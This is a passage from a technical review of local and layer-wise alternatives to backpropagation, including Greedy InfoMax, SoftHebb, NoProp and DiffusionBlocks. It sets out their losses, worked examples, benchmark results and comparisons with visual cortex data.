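Here $s_j$ is the score of patch $j$. The module's full loss averages $\ell_k$ over many such sets and sums the results over several values of $k$. The matrix $W_k^m$ acts as a small head, which the finished network doesn't need. If the right patch scores 6 and three wrong ones score 1 each, the fraction is 6/9 and the loss is 0.41. If the module had discarded everything that distinguishes the patches, all four would have the same score and the loss would be $\log 4=1.39$.

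For a set of $N$ patches, $\log N$ minus the loss for one step is a lower bound on the mutual information between $z_t^m$ and $z_{t+k}^m$. It is also a lower bound on the information that $z_t^m$ contains about the module's own input at the later position, $z_{t+k}^{m-1}$. A low loss therefore guarantees that the module has kept some information about its input, and this guarantee doesn't require the decoder that InfoPro needs.

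The guarantee covers only information that neighbouring patches share, so a module can discard the exact position of an edge without penalty. The guaranteed amount also can't exceed $\log N$, which is about 4 bits in the image experiments, where each correct patch was compared with 16 random ones. In practice a module needs more than 4 bits to do well, because the wrong patches change every time and a very short code would often fail to distinguish one of them from the correct patch.

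For the image experiments, Löwe and colleagues divided a ResNet-50 into three modules and trained it on STL-10, a dataset with ten classes, few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They then fitted a linear classifier to the output of the networks that had learned without labels.

| Loss | End-to-end | Separate modules |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, with labels | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Contrastive, without labels | 80.5% | 81.9% |

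Cutting the gradient between modules lowered accuracy by 6.2 points when the networks were trained with labels. Without labels it caused no measurable drop, since the end-to-end accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over four runs. The rows with and without labels are harder to compare with each other, because only the contrastive networks could learn from the unlabelled images. Backpropagation still assigned credit within each module, and each module covered a large part of the network.

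The speech experiments used smaller modules. Each of five convolutional layers had its own loss, and a recurrent layer after them combined information over time. Linear probes trained to identify the speaker from among 251 became more accurate with each layer. Contrastive predictive coding, the end-to-end method from which Greedy InfoMax takes its loss, gave similar results at every layer, even though its early layers learned only from a loss at the top. How accuracy changes with depth therefore seems to depend more on the objective than on whether gradients pass between layers. With a classification loss, however, probes were less accurate on the middle layers of the end-to-end network than on those of the greedily trained one.

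This is good evidence of progressive separability without global credit assignment, but speaker identity suits the loss because it stays the same from one fragment to the next. Speech sounds change quickly, and Greedy InfoMax identified 62.5% of them, compared with 64.9% for the end-to-end contrastive network and 77.7% for the supervised one. Without the recurrent layer, its accuracy fell to 50.8% on speech sounds but stayed above 99% on speakers.

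Löwe and colleagues also showed the image patches that most strongly activated selected units in each of the three image modules. Units in later modules seemed to respond to more meaningful content, but there were few examples and nobody scored a larger sample.

### Hebbian layers and large blocks

Greedy InfoMax uses backpropagation inside its modules. In 2022 Adrien Journé, Hector Garcia Rodriguez, Qinghai Guo and Timoleon Moraitis showed that Hebbian layers could do without it in networks with up to five hidden layers. In their method, SoftHebb, unit $k$ computes a weighted sum $u_k$ of its inputs $x_i$, and the units compete through a softmax:

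$$y_k=\frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{u_l/\tau}},\qquad \Delta w_{ik}=\eta\,y_k\,(x_i-u_kw_{ik})$$

Here $\tau$ sets how sharp the competition is and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term $u_kw_{ik}$ stops the weights from growing without limit, as in Oja's rule. For example, if a unit has weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the input is $(1,\,0)$, then $u_k=0.6$. With $y_k=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the weights become $(0.632,\,0.776)$, which are closer to the input and still have a length of almost exactly 1. Only the most active unit learns in this way. The update has the opposite sign for all the others, which turns their weights away from the input and leads different units to learn different features.

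With a linear classifier on top, SoftHebb reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, 80.3% on CIFAR-10, 76.2% on STL-10 and 27.3% on ImageNet. Adding layers improved accuracy, which had seldom happened in earlier Hebbian networks, and the preferred inputs of individual units became more complex with depth. The layers also became wider with depth, from 96 to 384 to 1,536 channels in the three convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet result is far below the 58.1% that Belilovsky and colleagues obtained with labels and linear heads.

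Larger blocks do much better on ImageNet. In 2024 Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui, David Krueger, Yann LeCun and Stéphane Deny divided a ResNet-50 into its four main blocks and trained each one with the Barlow Twins loss. This loss compares two distorted copies of every image, for example with different crops and colours. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ on one copy and feature $j$ on the other,

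$$\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first term rewards features that stay the same under the distortions. The second penalises features that repeat one another, which directly counteracts the collapse that a linear head can cause. In the earlier two-dimensional example, weight decay and a linear head left the first layer with only one direction, so any two of its features would be perfectly correlated and the Barlow Twins loss would be high.

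A linear probe on the block-wise network reached 70.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.6% after end-to-end training with the same loss. But each block contains 9 to 18 convolutional layers, so backpropagation still coordinated most neighbouring layers.

### Width in place of credit assignment

In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) asked whether layers trained one at a time could compete with end-to-end backpropagation if they were wide enough to carry information that doesn't reduce their own losses.

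They trained convolutional networks with four and eight layers on CIFAR-10, using the Barlow Twins loss. The basic four-layer network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels, and they multiplied all the widths by factors from 0.25 to 32. In the layer-wise version, they trained each layer for 250 passes through the data with a temporary two-layer head, then froze the layer and discarded the head before starting the next. The end-to-end version trained for 1,000 passes with a single loss at the top. To measure accuracy, they took the 200 training images whose final activations were most similar to those of a test image and let them vote on its class. They chose the learning rate and other settings to suit end-to-end training, so the comparison favors that method.

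These are the final accuracies of the four-layer networks in one set of runs:

| Width | End-to-end | Layer-wise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 55.4% | 50.4% |
| 1× | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| 4× | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| 8× | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 16× | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| 32× | 75.4% | 78.3% |

Widening the network from 1 to 32 times its basic width added an average of 14.76 points with layer-wise training and 7.97 points with end-to-end training, over three random starting points. At 32 times the basic width, layer-wise training scored higher in all three runs.

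Much of this lead came from a late decline in the end-to-end network. In the run shown, its accuracy peaked at 77.4% after 260 passes and then fell to 75.4%. The lead was 2.9 points at the end of the run, but it shrinks to 0.9 when measured against the end-to-end network's peak. With a gradually lowered learning rate, the end-to-end network finished at 77.1%.

The eight-layer networks were up to 16 times the basic width. Widening them raised accuracy by 12.01 points with layer-wise training and only 0.07 points with end-to-end training, and the two methods finished almost level. The accuracy of the end-to-end networks again fell late in training, and their peak accuracy was still higher than that of the layer-wise networks. With SimCLR, a contrastive loss, the widest four-layer networks reached 76.2% with end-to-end training and 75.9% with layer-wise training. On CIFAR-100, layer-wise training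 was more accurate at the greatest width. The SimCLR and CIFAR-100 comparisons each used only one random starting point.

At 32 times the basic width, the end-to-end network reached a lower Barlow Twins loss even though its accuracy was worse, so a lower loss no longer meant better separation of the classes. The result therefore partly reflects a mismatch between the training objective and the test. A loss that tracked the classes more closely might restore the advantage of end-to-end training.

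Mansur and Zylberberg also measured how far apart the class averages are relative to the variation within each class, and how evenly those differences are spread over independent directions. In the widest four-layer network, both measures rose with every layer added by greedy training and ended above the highest values the end-to-end network reached. This suggests that the classes became progressively easier to separate even though each layer learned alone. However, each layer also had twice as many channels as the one before and took input from more of the image. Without an untrained version for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the rise these differences explain.

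Making a network wider can substitute for credit assignment, but it takes many more weights. The number of weights between two layers is proportional to the product of their widths, so making the four-layer network 32 times wider increases its convolutional weights from about 0.4 million to about 400 million.

### The visual cortex as a yardstick

Classification accuracy gives little information about what the middle layers of a network represent. The visual cortex is a useful comparison because its areas form a rough sequence. V1 responds to simple local patterns, V2 and V4 to more complicated ones, and the lateral occipital complex (LOC) and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) to objects. If a network builds a similar hierarchy, its early layers should resemble V1 and its later layers should resemble LOC and IT.

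Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their units one to one. Researchers show both systems the same images and record the pattern of activity each image produces. In a network the pattern covers the units of a layer, and in a brain scan it covers voxels, the small volumes of tissue the scanner measures. For every pair of images, they calculate how dissimilar the two patterns are, usually as one minus their correlation. This gives a table of dissimilarities for each system, and the score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two tables. The score is high if, for example, a cat and a dog produce similar patterns in both systems while a cat and a lorry produce different ones.

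*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used RSA to compare four learning rules and an untrained baseline on one architecture. The network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and it learned from 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. The brain data came from scans of three people as they viewed 720 photographs of objects. The study compared the first convolutional layer with V1 and the third with LOC.

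| Learning rule | Output error at convolutional weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | V1 | LOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Exact | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | Through random weights | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | None | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Spike timing | None | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Untrained | None | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |

The spike-timing rule strengthens a connection when the input fires shortly before the receiving unit and weakens it when the input fires shortly after. The predictive-coding version has a settling loop, but the labels train only a separate readout, so the loop carries no classification error. Neither condition is a pure test of local learning, because backpropagation trained the fully connected layers in both. In the spike-timing network, it also trained the scaling parameters of the convolutional layers' batch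 normalisation, a step that rescales activations using averages over many images.

### A result that depended on the analysis

Leutenegger's later work undermined most of the original interpretation of the V1 scores, which seemed to show that training makes a network less like early visual cortex. Earlier studies by other groups had also found that untrained networks can match V1 about as well as trained ones.

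The networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide but compared with the brain using images 224 pixels wide. Leutenegger (2026) repeated the comparison at six image sizes in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*. At V1, the untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the backpropagation-trained network with 224-pixel images, but this lead disappeared at 32 pixels. The average brightness of each image scored 0.054 on its own, as high as any of the networks.

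Another apparent difference came from a programming error. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, Leutenegger (2026) originally concluded that predictive coding and spike-timing rules preserve similarity to V1 better than backpropagation does. But in the networks trained with those two rules, batch normalisation had wrongly adjusted to each batch of test images. With the error fixed, the predictive-coding network's V1 score fell by 0.040 during training, compared with 0.031 for backpropagation.

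Even the repaired comparison depended on how one normalises the brain data. Each voxel has an average response, and the pattern for every image contains the profile of these averages. If the analysis doesn't remove this profile, two patterns look similar whenever both images drive the area strongly, and the table of dissimilarities mostly reflects how strongly the area responds to each image. The untrained network's table happened to have more of this structure than the trained network's.

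Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, tested this explanation on a second dataset with eight people. With the profile left in, the untrained network led the trained one by 0.116, and was ahead in all eight people. With the standard normalisation, it trailed by 0.012, and was behind in all eight. Removing the profile from the original data cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

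A different method, regularised linear regression from the network's features to each voxel's response, gave better predictions for the backpropagation network than for the untrained one in both datasets. It also showed that V1 responses provide little evidence about learning rules. In the second dataset, with features from a 4 × 4 grid of image regions, brightness and local contrast alone predicted V1 responses with a correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the backpropagation network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

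The results for LOC are more stable. Backpropagation's lead over the untrained network remained when Leutenegger standardised the network's units, and it also appeared in a similar object-selective region in all eight people in the second dataset. So learning seems to make later layers more like object areas. But the original comparison found no significant difference at LOC between any two of the learning rules, so it can't show that the learning has to use a global error.

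The predictive-coding network scored above the untrained one at LOC, even though its learning rule never changed the filters in the third layer, which was matched to LOC, and changed those in the first layer by only about 2%. Its higher score must therefore come from changes in earlier layers or from batch normalisation, so it is weak evidence of what predictive coding can learn.

### Layer-wise models of cortical areas

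Models designed around the cortex are a fairer test of local learning. In 2024 Nikhil Parthasarathy, Olivier Hénaff and Eero Simoncelli trained two stages of a network separately, each on image patches and distortions suited to its capacity. Early stages can compute only simple functions of small regions, so they received small patches and mild distortions. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-Wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) reports that the resulting model predicted the responses of V2 neurons better than any earlier model. But each stage needed its own set of images, whereas all areas of a brain learn from the same stream.

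Yerxa and colleagues removed this requirement by building the difference between stages into the loss. They trained a three-stage version of AlexNet on eight-frame videos made by gradually moving, resizing and dimming a photograph. The loss averages each stage's activations over a region of the image and a number of frames. Both double from one stage to the next, so the first stage averages over two frames, the second over four and the third over all eight.

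For each video $b$, the loss scales the activation vector of every frame to length 1 and averages these vectors to get a centre $c_b$. If the vectors point in different directions they partly cancel, and the centre is short. With the centres as the columns of a matrix $C$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\lVert C\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert C\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Take two videos. If both centres have length 1 and point in the same direction, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. If they are at right angles, it is 2. If they are at right angles but have length 0.5, it is 1. Training therefore favours features that stay constant within a video and differ between videos. This is a simplified way to increase manifold capacity, the number of such sets of activations that a linear classifier can separate.

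The researchers used linear regression to predict the recorded responses of macaque neurons, 102 in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4. In all three areas, the layer-wise network predicted the responses better than the same architecture trained end to end on labels. It did about as well as a supervised network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, one of the best earlier models of V2. With a classifier added, it was much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs than the supervised network, but it was more accurate on distorted and stylised ones, and its errors on those were more like people's.

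In a follow-up experiment to isolate the effect of credit assignment, Yerxa and colleagues kept the architecture, videos and three losses but let gradients flow between the stages. Predictions became slightly worse in all three areas. Training the whole network on the final loss alone also gave slightly worse predictions than layer-wise training. Global credit assignment is therefore unnecessary for this match with the cortex, at least in a three-stage network.

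The match is weaker evidence on whether layers take on different roles by themselves, because the losses gave each stage a different scale from the start, just as *FFR* gave each block different targets. The comparison between models also used whichever layer predicted an area best, so it didn't test the order of the layers. A separate experiment did, by varying the size of the images and the amount of movement during training. Each stage predicted its own area best when both were in proportion to its receptive field, the region of the image that affects a unit.

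### How much comes from the architecture

Receptive fields and tolerance to shifts grow with depth before any learning, as in the neocognitron. In Leutenegger's network, the 3 × 3 filters and 2 × 2 pooling give units in the three convolutional layers receptive fields of 4 × 4, 10 × 10 and 22 × 22 pixels, whatever the weights. This built-in growth weakens the visual evidence from Greedy InfoMax and SoftHebb, as it did for deep belief networks.

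Comparing accuracy before and after training gives a better idea of what learning adds. The table also includes *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, whose four-layer system learns through several Hebbian-style rules.

| Network and task | Before learning | After local learning | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy InfoMax, STL-10 | 27.0% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| Greedy InfoMax, speakers | 1.9% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
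| Greedy InfoMax, speech sounds | 27.6% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| VisNet hierarchy, CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |

On STL-10, where chance is 10%, the untrained network accounts for 17 of the 72 points by which the trained one beats chance. For speakers it accounts for almost nothing. The VisNet hierarchy is an exception, with 51 of 70 points present before learning, because its designers built in filters for colour and orientation. Other networks have to learn such filters, so this figure measures how useful they are more than the effect of depth or pooling. (Its end-to-end figure comes from an ordinary convolutional network of about the same size.)

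In the macaque recordings, the architecture explains much of the match with V1. Supervised training predicted V1 responses only modestly better than random weights, and hand-designed oriented filters did better than any of the learned models. But the random network came close to the trained ones only when the regression could combine hundreds of its units for each neuron. With a handful of units per neuron, the trained networks were clearly better, because learning had concentrated the relevant information in fewer units. A score based on thousands of units can hide this difference.

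The architecture therefore accounts for nearly all of the growth in pattern size and tolerance to position, and a good part of the resemblance to V1. It accounts for much less of the separability of classes, unless its designers build useful filters into it. It is unknown how the architecture's share changes from layer to layer in these networks, because the untrained baselines in the table were measured only at the final output.

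## From 2025: NoProp, where each block's representation is fixed in advance

In the local methods described so far, training determines which features each layer passes on. In *NoProp*, Li, Teh and Pascanu (2025) instead fixed the form of these representations in advance, so that each block of their image classifiers passes a noisy copy of the label to the next. They presented this as a first step towards learning methods that don't build hierarchical representations, "at least not in the usual sense".

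The idea comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. NoProp applies the same process to a label.

### Recovering a label from noise

Each class $y$ has an embedding $u_y$, a list of numbers that stands for it. In the simplest version the embedding is one-hot, so with ten classes it has nine zeros and a single 1. In other versions the network learns the embeddings, which have either 20 numbers or as many as the image has pixel values. Each image-sized embedding starts out as a typical training image of its class.

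A list of the same length, the state $z_t$, passes from block $t$ to the next block. During training, the states don't come from running the network. They come from the label:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u_y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A fixed noise schedule sets $\bar\alpha_t$, which rises from nearly 0 before the first block to nearly 1 after the last, so the state changes from almost pure noise to an almost clean label. With one-hot labels and $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the entry for the correct class averages 0.71, the others average 0, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.71.

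Training block $t$ takes four steps:

1. Take a labelled image $x$ and look up the embedding $u_y$ of its label.
2. Make a noisy label $z_{t-1}$ with the formula above.
3. Feed the image and the noisy label to the block, which computes $\hat u_t(z_{t-1},x)$, an estimate of the clean embedding.
4. Backpropagate the error of this estimate through the block and update its weights.

Each block can be trained without running the others, so training needs no forward or backward pass through the whole network. The blocks could train in parallel, although Li and colleagues updated them one after another.

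Each block is a small network. It passes the image through convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, and the noisy label through separate fully connected layers. Further layers combine the two outputs and produce a probability for each class. The estimate $\hat u_t$ is the average of the class embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.

At inference there is no label to start from. The chain begins with pure noise, $z_0$, and each block moves the state towards its own estimate:

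$$z_t=b_t\,z_{t-1}+a_t\,\hat u_t+\sqrt{c_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Let $v_t=1-\bar\alpha_t$ be the variance of the noise in state $z_t$, and let $r=\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t$. The coefficients are then

$$a_t=(1-r)\,\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{v_{t-1}},\qquad b_t=\sqrt r\,\frac{v_t}{v_{t-1}},\qquad c_t=(1-r)\,\frac{v_t}{v_{t-1}}$$

These values follow from Bayes' rule, and they give the next block the kind of input it had in training. For example, if $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 across a block, then $a_t=0.53$, $b_t=0.40$ and $c_t=0.375$. The correct class's entry averages $\sqrt{0.2}=0.45$ before the block. If the block's estimate is right, the entry averages $0.53+0.40\times0.45=0.71$ afterwards, with a variance of $0.40^2\times0.8+0.375=0.5$, as the noise formula gives for $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$. After the last block, a linear layer followed by a softmax turns the state into class probabilities.

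### The loss and the signal-to-noise ratio

The loss for block $t$ on one example has three terms:

$$\mathcal L_t=-\log\hat p_{\text{out}}(y\mid z_T)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_0\mid y)\,\|\,p(z_0)\big)+\frac{T\eta}{2}\big(\mathrm{SNR}(t)-\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)\big)\,\lVert\hat u_t(z_{t-1},x)-u_y\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the output layer to predict the class from the final state. This state, too, comes from the noise formula, so the output layer learns without any images. The second term measures how far $q(z_0\mid y)$, the distribution of the noisiest training state, is from $p(z_0)$, the pure noise that starts the chain at inference. The third term trains the block. $T$ is the number of blocks and $\eta$ is a constant the designer chooses.

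The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the label in a state with the strength of the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(t)=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio determines how much a state reveals about the class. With ten one-hot classes, choosing the state's largest entry would give the right label about 20% of the time at a ratio of 0.25, 34% at a ratio of 1 and 90% at a ratio of 9.

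The increase in this ratio across a block sets the weight of the block's error. When $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 1 and the weight is 0.75. When $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the ratio goes from 4 to 19 and the weight is 15. The weights come from a lower bound on $\log p(y\mid x)$, the log-probability that the whole chain assigns to the correct label. In this bound, each block contributes the divergence between the step it takes and the step it would take if it knew the label. Both steps are Gaussian with variance $c_t$ and differ only in their means, so the divergence is

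$$\frac{a_t^2}{2c_t}\lVert\hat u_t-u_y\rVert^2=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{SNR}(t)-\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)\big)\lVert\hat u_t-u_y\rVert^2$$

The blocks can learn separately because the noise formula in this derivation fixes the distribution of every state, so the weights of block $t$ appear in only one term of the bound. With one-hot labels, improving each block on its own improves a single objective for the whole network, which is not true of layer-wise classification losses. However, the objective is only a bound on the quantity of interest, and it is separable only because the designer fixed in advance what the blocks exchange.

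When the network learns the label embeddings, the blocks do not train fully independently, because each block's loss changes the embeddings that all of them use as a target. The output layer's loss keeps the embeddings of different classes from collapsing together.

### Accuracy and memory

Li and colleagues tested networks of ten blocks against a baseline trained end to end. The baseline has blocks of the same design, each of which also receives the image, and it combines their estimates in much the same way:

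$$z_t=(1-g_t)\,z_{t-1}+g_t\,\hat u_t(z_{t-1},x)$$

The numbers $g_t$ are learned, and backpropagation runs through all ten blocks from a loss at the output. These are the test accuracies and the graphics memory used in training, with one-hot labels, from the 2025 version of *NoProp*:

| Dataset | Accuracy, backpropagation | Accuracy, NoProp | Memory, backpropagation | Memory, NoProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
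| MNIST | 99.46% | 99.47% | 0.87 GB | 0.49 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.92% | 79.25% | 1.17 GB | 0.64 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.85% | 45.93% | 1.73 GB | 1.23 GB |

With embeddings the size of an image, NoProp scored higher on CIFAR-10 (80.54% against 79.58%) and lower on CIFAR-100 (46.06% against 47.80%). Each figure is an average over only three trained networks, each run five times because inference is random.

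The two methods differed more on the training images. On CIFAR-10, the one-hot baseline classified 99.98% of them correctly and NoProp 95.02%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 98.63% and 84.97%. The closer fit from end-to-end training brought almost no benefit on new images. Li and colleagues did not use data augmentation, which limits this kind of overfitting by adding altered copies of the training images. With augmentation, the baseline's better fit might have given it an advantage.

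Two other variants use a single block for every noise level and apply it in 1,000 small steps. Their best results were 75.18% on CIFAR-10 and 37.57% on CIFAR-100, below those of the ten-block version. Li and colleagues thought this was probably because of the extra input that indicates the noise level. Another difference is that each block in the ten-block version handles only one noise level.

NoProp's accuracy is ordinary for a local method. Wu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Their networks reached about 78% with greedy layer-wise training and 82–83% with local losses that Arild Nøkland and Lars Eidnes proposed in 2019. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 89.37% on CIFAR-10 and 63.52% on CIFAR-100 for a 17-layer network trained without any backward pass.

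Standard end-to-end networks do better still. Sakamoto and Sato's ResNet-50 reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10, and *LocalProp* (2026) gives a reference figure of 85.20% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, though pretraining on other images may have raised it. Differences in size and augmentation probably explain part of these gaps.

The final version of *NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2026) makes more modest claims than the 2025 version. The 2025 abstract described a family of "gradient-free" methods and reported higher accuracy than other methods that avoid backpropagation. The new abstract drops both statements, refers to blocks instead of layers, and says that backpropagation is used within each block. The claim about hierarchy is unchanged.

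### What the blocks can pass on

To defend that claim, Li and colleagues argue that forward and backward passes spread information through a network so that each layer's representation fits its neighbours'. Without these passes, something else has to make the blocks compatible. In NoProp, the designer does this by fixing the representations in advance. They conclude that NoProp doesn't learn representations and that the ones it uses don't become more abstract in later blocks.

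The noise formula supports this conclusion. It makes each training state from the label and random noise, without using the image, so

$$q(z_t\mid x,y)=q(z_t\mid y)$$

Given the label, the state is independent of the image, so it carries no information about the image beyond the label. A black dog on grass and a white dog on a sofa produce states with the same distribution. A block therefore can't learn to use an edge, a texture or the shape of an ear found by the block before it, because the states it trains on never contain such features.

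The same independence determines what an ideal block would compute. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given both inputs is

$$p(y\mid z_{t-1},x)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\;q(z_{t-1}\mid y)$$

and the squared error is smallest when the block averages the embeddings with these probabilities as weights. The first factor is the evidence from the image, which is the same for every block. Only the second factor, the evidence from the noisy label, changes with depth. The loss thus gives the tenth block no reason to extract more abstract features from the image than the first. The tenth block may even learn poorer ones, since its noisy label almost gives away the answer.

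At inference the independence no longer holds, because each state now depends on the image through the earlier blocks' estimates. A state might combine the embeddings for "cat" and "dog" because the image is ambiguous. But the next block learned from states in which any sign of a second class was random noise, so it was not trained to use such a combination as information about the image. It also learned from noisy versions of the correct label, whereas at inference the earlier blocks may have produced a wrong one.

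Each NoProp block starts from the previous block's estimate but doesn't depend on other blocks' learned features, so there is no compositional dependence between blocks in the sense used here. With one-hot labels and the same noise schedule, it should even be possible to replace the sixth block with the sixth block of a separately trained network. This would probably fail in an ordinary network because neighbouring layers co-adapt, as Yosinski and colleagues found.

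The designer also determines the other two kinds of hierarchy between blocks. The noise schedule sets how easily the class can be read from each training state, so a probe on these states would mostly measure the schedule. The schedule also gives the blocks different tasks. The first has to classify the image almost unaided, while the last mainly has to remove the remaining noise from a nearly finished answer.

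Li and colleagues suggest that NoProp's performance raises the question of whether deep learning needs representation learning at all. The comparison with backpropagation is weak evidence for this because the baseline has the same unusual architecture, in which each block receives the whole image and passes on a mixture of class embeddings. With ten classes, ten probabilities fully describe the block's contribution to the state, even when the embeddings are as large as images. Backpropagation could in principle use those probabilities to encode something other than the classes, but there is little room in them for a description of edges or parts. Both networks can therefore hardly build a hierarchy from block to block. The experiment shows that global credit assignment adds little to the test accuracy of this design, but it does not show that a network with free activations could do without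 its hierarchy.

### Features inside the blocks

NoProp may still learn a hierarchy within each block, where the image passes through several convolutional layers that backpropagation trains together, as in an ordinary classifier. A ten-block network could then contain ten small hierarchies, each starting from the pixels.

The only known test of features inside the blocks uses time series instead of images. In *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification*, Kapš, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) adapted NoProp to one-dimensional data and tested it on 112 datasets, including heart recordings and sensor measurements. They wanted to see whether its convolutional filters learn useful patterns or merely work as random ones. Classification can work well with enough random filters. ROCKET, a standard method for time series, typically uses 10,000 of them and trains only a linear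 classifier on top.

Normally, the layer after the convolutional layers receives each filter's output at every time step. In their test, Kapš and colleagues used global average pooling, so that this layer received only each filter's average output. They reasoned that a classifier built on random filters needs many numbers and should do worse after this change, whereas learned filters can convey the important information in a few. Pooling can hurt any network, so they made the same change in networks of the same architecture trained by backpropagation and compared the changes in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

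| Learning rule | Change with this rule | Change with backpropagation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | −0.226 | −0.201 | −0.025 |
| Direct random target projection | −0.101 | −0.046 | −0.055 |
| NoProp | +0.007 | −0.006 | +0.013 |

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error to each layer through fixed random weights, and direct random target projection sends the label instead. With both rules, pooling did more harm than with backpropagation, which suggests that the filters had learned little. For direct feedback alignment, the search for the best settings had frozen the filters at their random starting values, so both versions used random filters. Pooling did not harm NoProp, and Kapš and colleagues concluded that its blocks learn convolutional features.

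The conclusion is plausible, since backpropagation trains the filters, but the test may not be sensitive enough to prove it. Each NoProp block had six convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, compared with three in the other networks. If each pooling step halves the length, a typical series of 315 time steps shrinks to about 5 positions in a NoProp block and about 39 in the others. Averaging over 5 positions discards much less than averaging over 39, so even random filters might have passed the test in NoProp's architecture. Testing a version of NoProp with frozen random filters would help settle this.

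The test also can't show whether the features form a hierarchy, because it uses only the output of the last convolutional layer. Kapš and colleagues tracked how the weights of individual layers became organised during training, but only for the other two rules and backpropagation, and on a single dataset. There seem to be no published measurements of what successive layers inside a NoProp block represent.

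Their experiments with different depths give some indirect evidence. Performance rose sharply from one block to three, then levelled off, with negligible gains beyond five. Adding convolutional layers inside each block kept helping past that number, and the average score was highest with six layers per block. The best number of layers grew with the length of the series, from three for the shortest to eight for those of 500 to 1,000 steps. Depth inside a block therefore seems to do something that a longer chain of blocks doesn't. It could be composing features, but deeper convolutional layers also cover more of the series at once, which would help with long series regardless of the features.

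The levelling off also fits the Bayesian calculation above. If every block makes its own estimate from the same image, a few blocks can correct one another's errors, but adding more soon provides no new evidence.

With its best settings, NoProp had an average F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for ROCKET and 0.84 for InceptionTime, a set of convolutional networks trained end to end. NoProp used 38% less memory than backpropagation on the same architecture but took 48% longer to train, because Kapš and colleagues trained the blocks one after another. They confirmed that the method works outside image classification, but they didn't repeat the original image experiments.

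### Denoising in larger networks

Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They criticised NoProp for coming with its own convolutional architecture and for having been tested only on classification, which leaves it unclear how to apply the method elsewhere. Their procedure converts an existing residual network, in particular a transformer, into blocks that train separately:

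1. Divide the layers into a few blocks of consecutive layers.
2. Assign each block a range of noise levels, from the noisiest for the first block to the cleanest for the last.
3. Give each block the original input $x$, a noisy version of the target $y$ and the noise level, and train it to recover $y$.

The noisy target is $y+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. If block $b$ produces the estimate $D_b$ and its step lowers the noise from $\sigma_{b-1}$ to $\sigma_b$, the state moves part of the way towards the estimate:

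$$z_b=z_{b-1}+\frac{\sigma_{b-1}-\sigma_b}{\sigma_{b-1}}\big(D_b-z_{b-1}\big)$$

For example, going from a noise level of 4 to 1 moves the state three quarters of the way. The formula has the same form as a residual connection, so the conversion leaves most of the network unchanged.

Shing and colleagues divide the noise levels among the blocks so that each block receives an equal share of the levels drawn in training. Most draws come from the middle of the range, where denoising is hardest, so the middle blocks cover narrower ranges than the outer ones.

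In NoProp's own architecture, this version reached 46.88% on CIFAR-100, between the 46.06% for NoProp and the 47.80% for backpropagation that Li and colleagues had reported. The results on transformers are more informative about depth. A 12-layer vision transformer trained end to end on CIFAR-100 reached 60.25% accuracy. Divided into three blocks of four layers, it reached 59.30%, while a version trained with Forward-Forward reached only 7.85%. Each block starts again from the original image, so no image feature in the divided network can be built by more than four layers. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point without the other eight levels of possible composition. But 60% is a modest result on this dataset, and a network that made better use of its 12 layers might have lost more.

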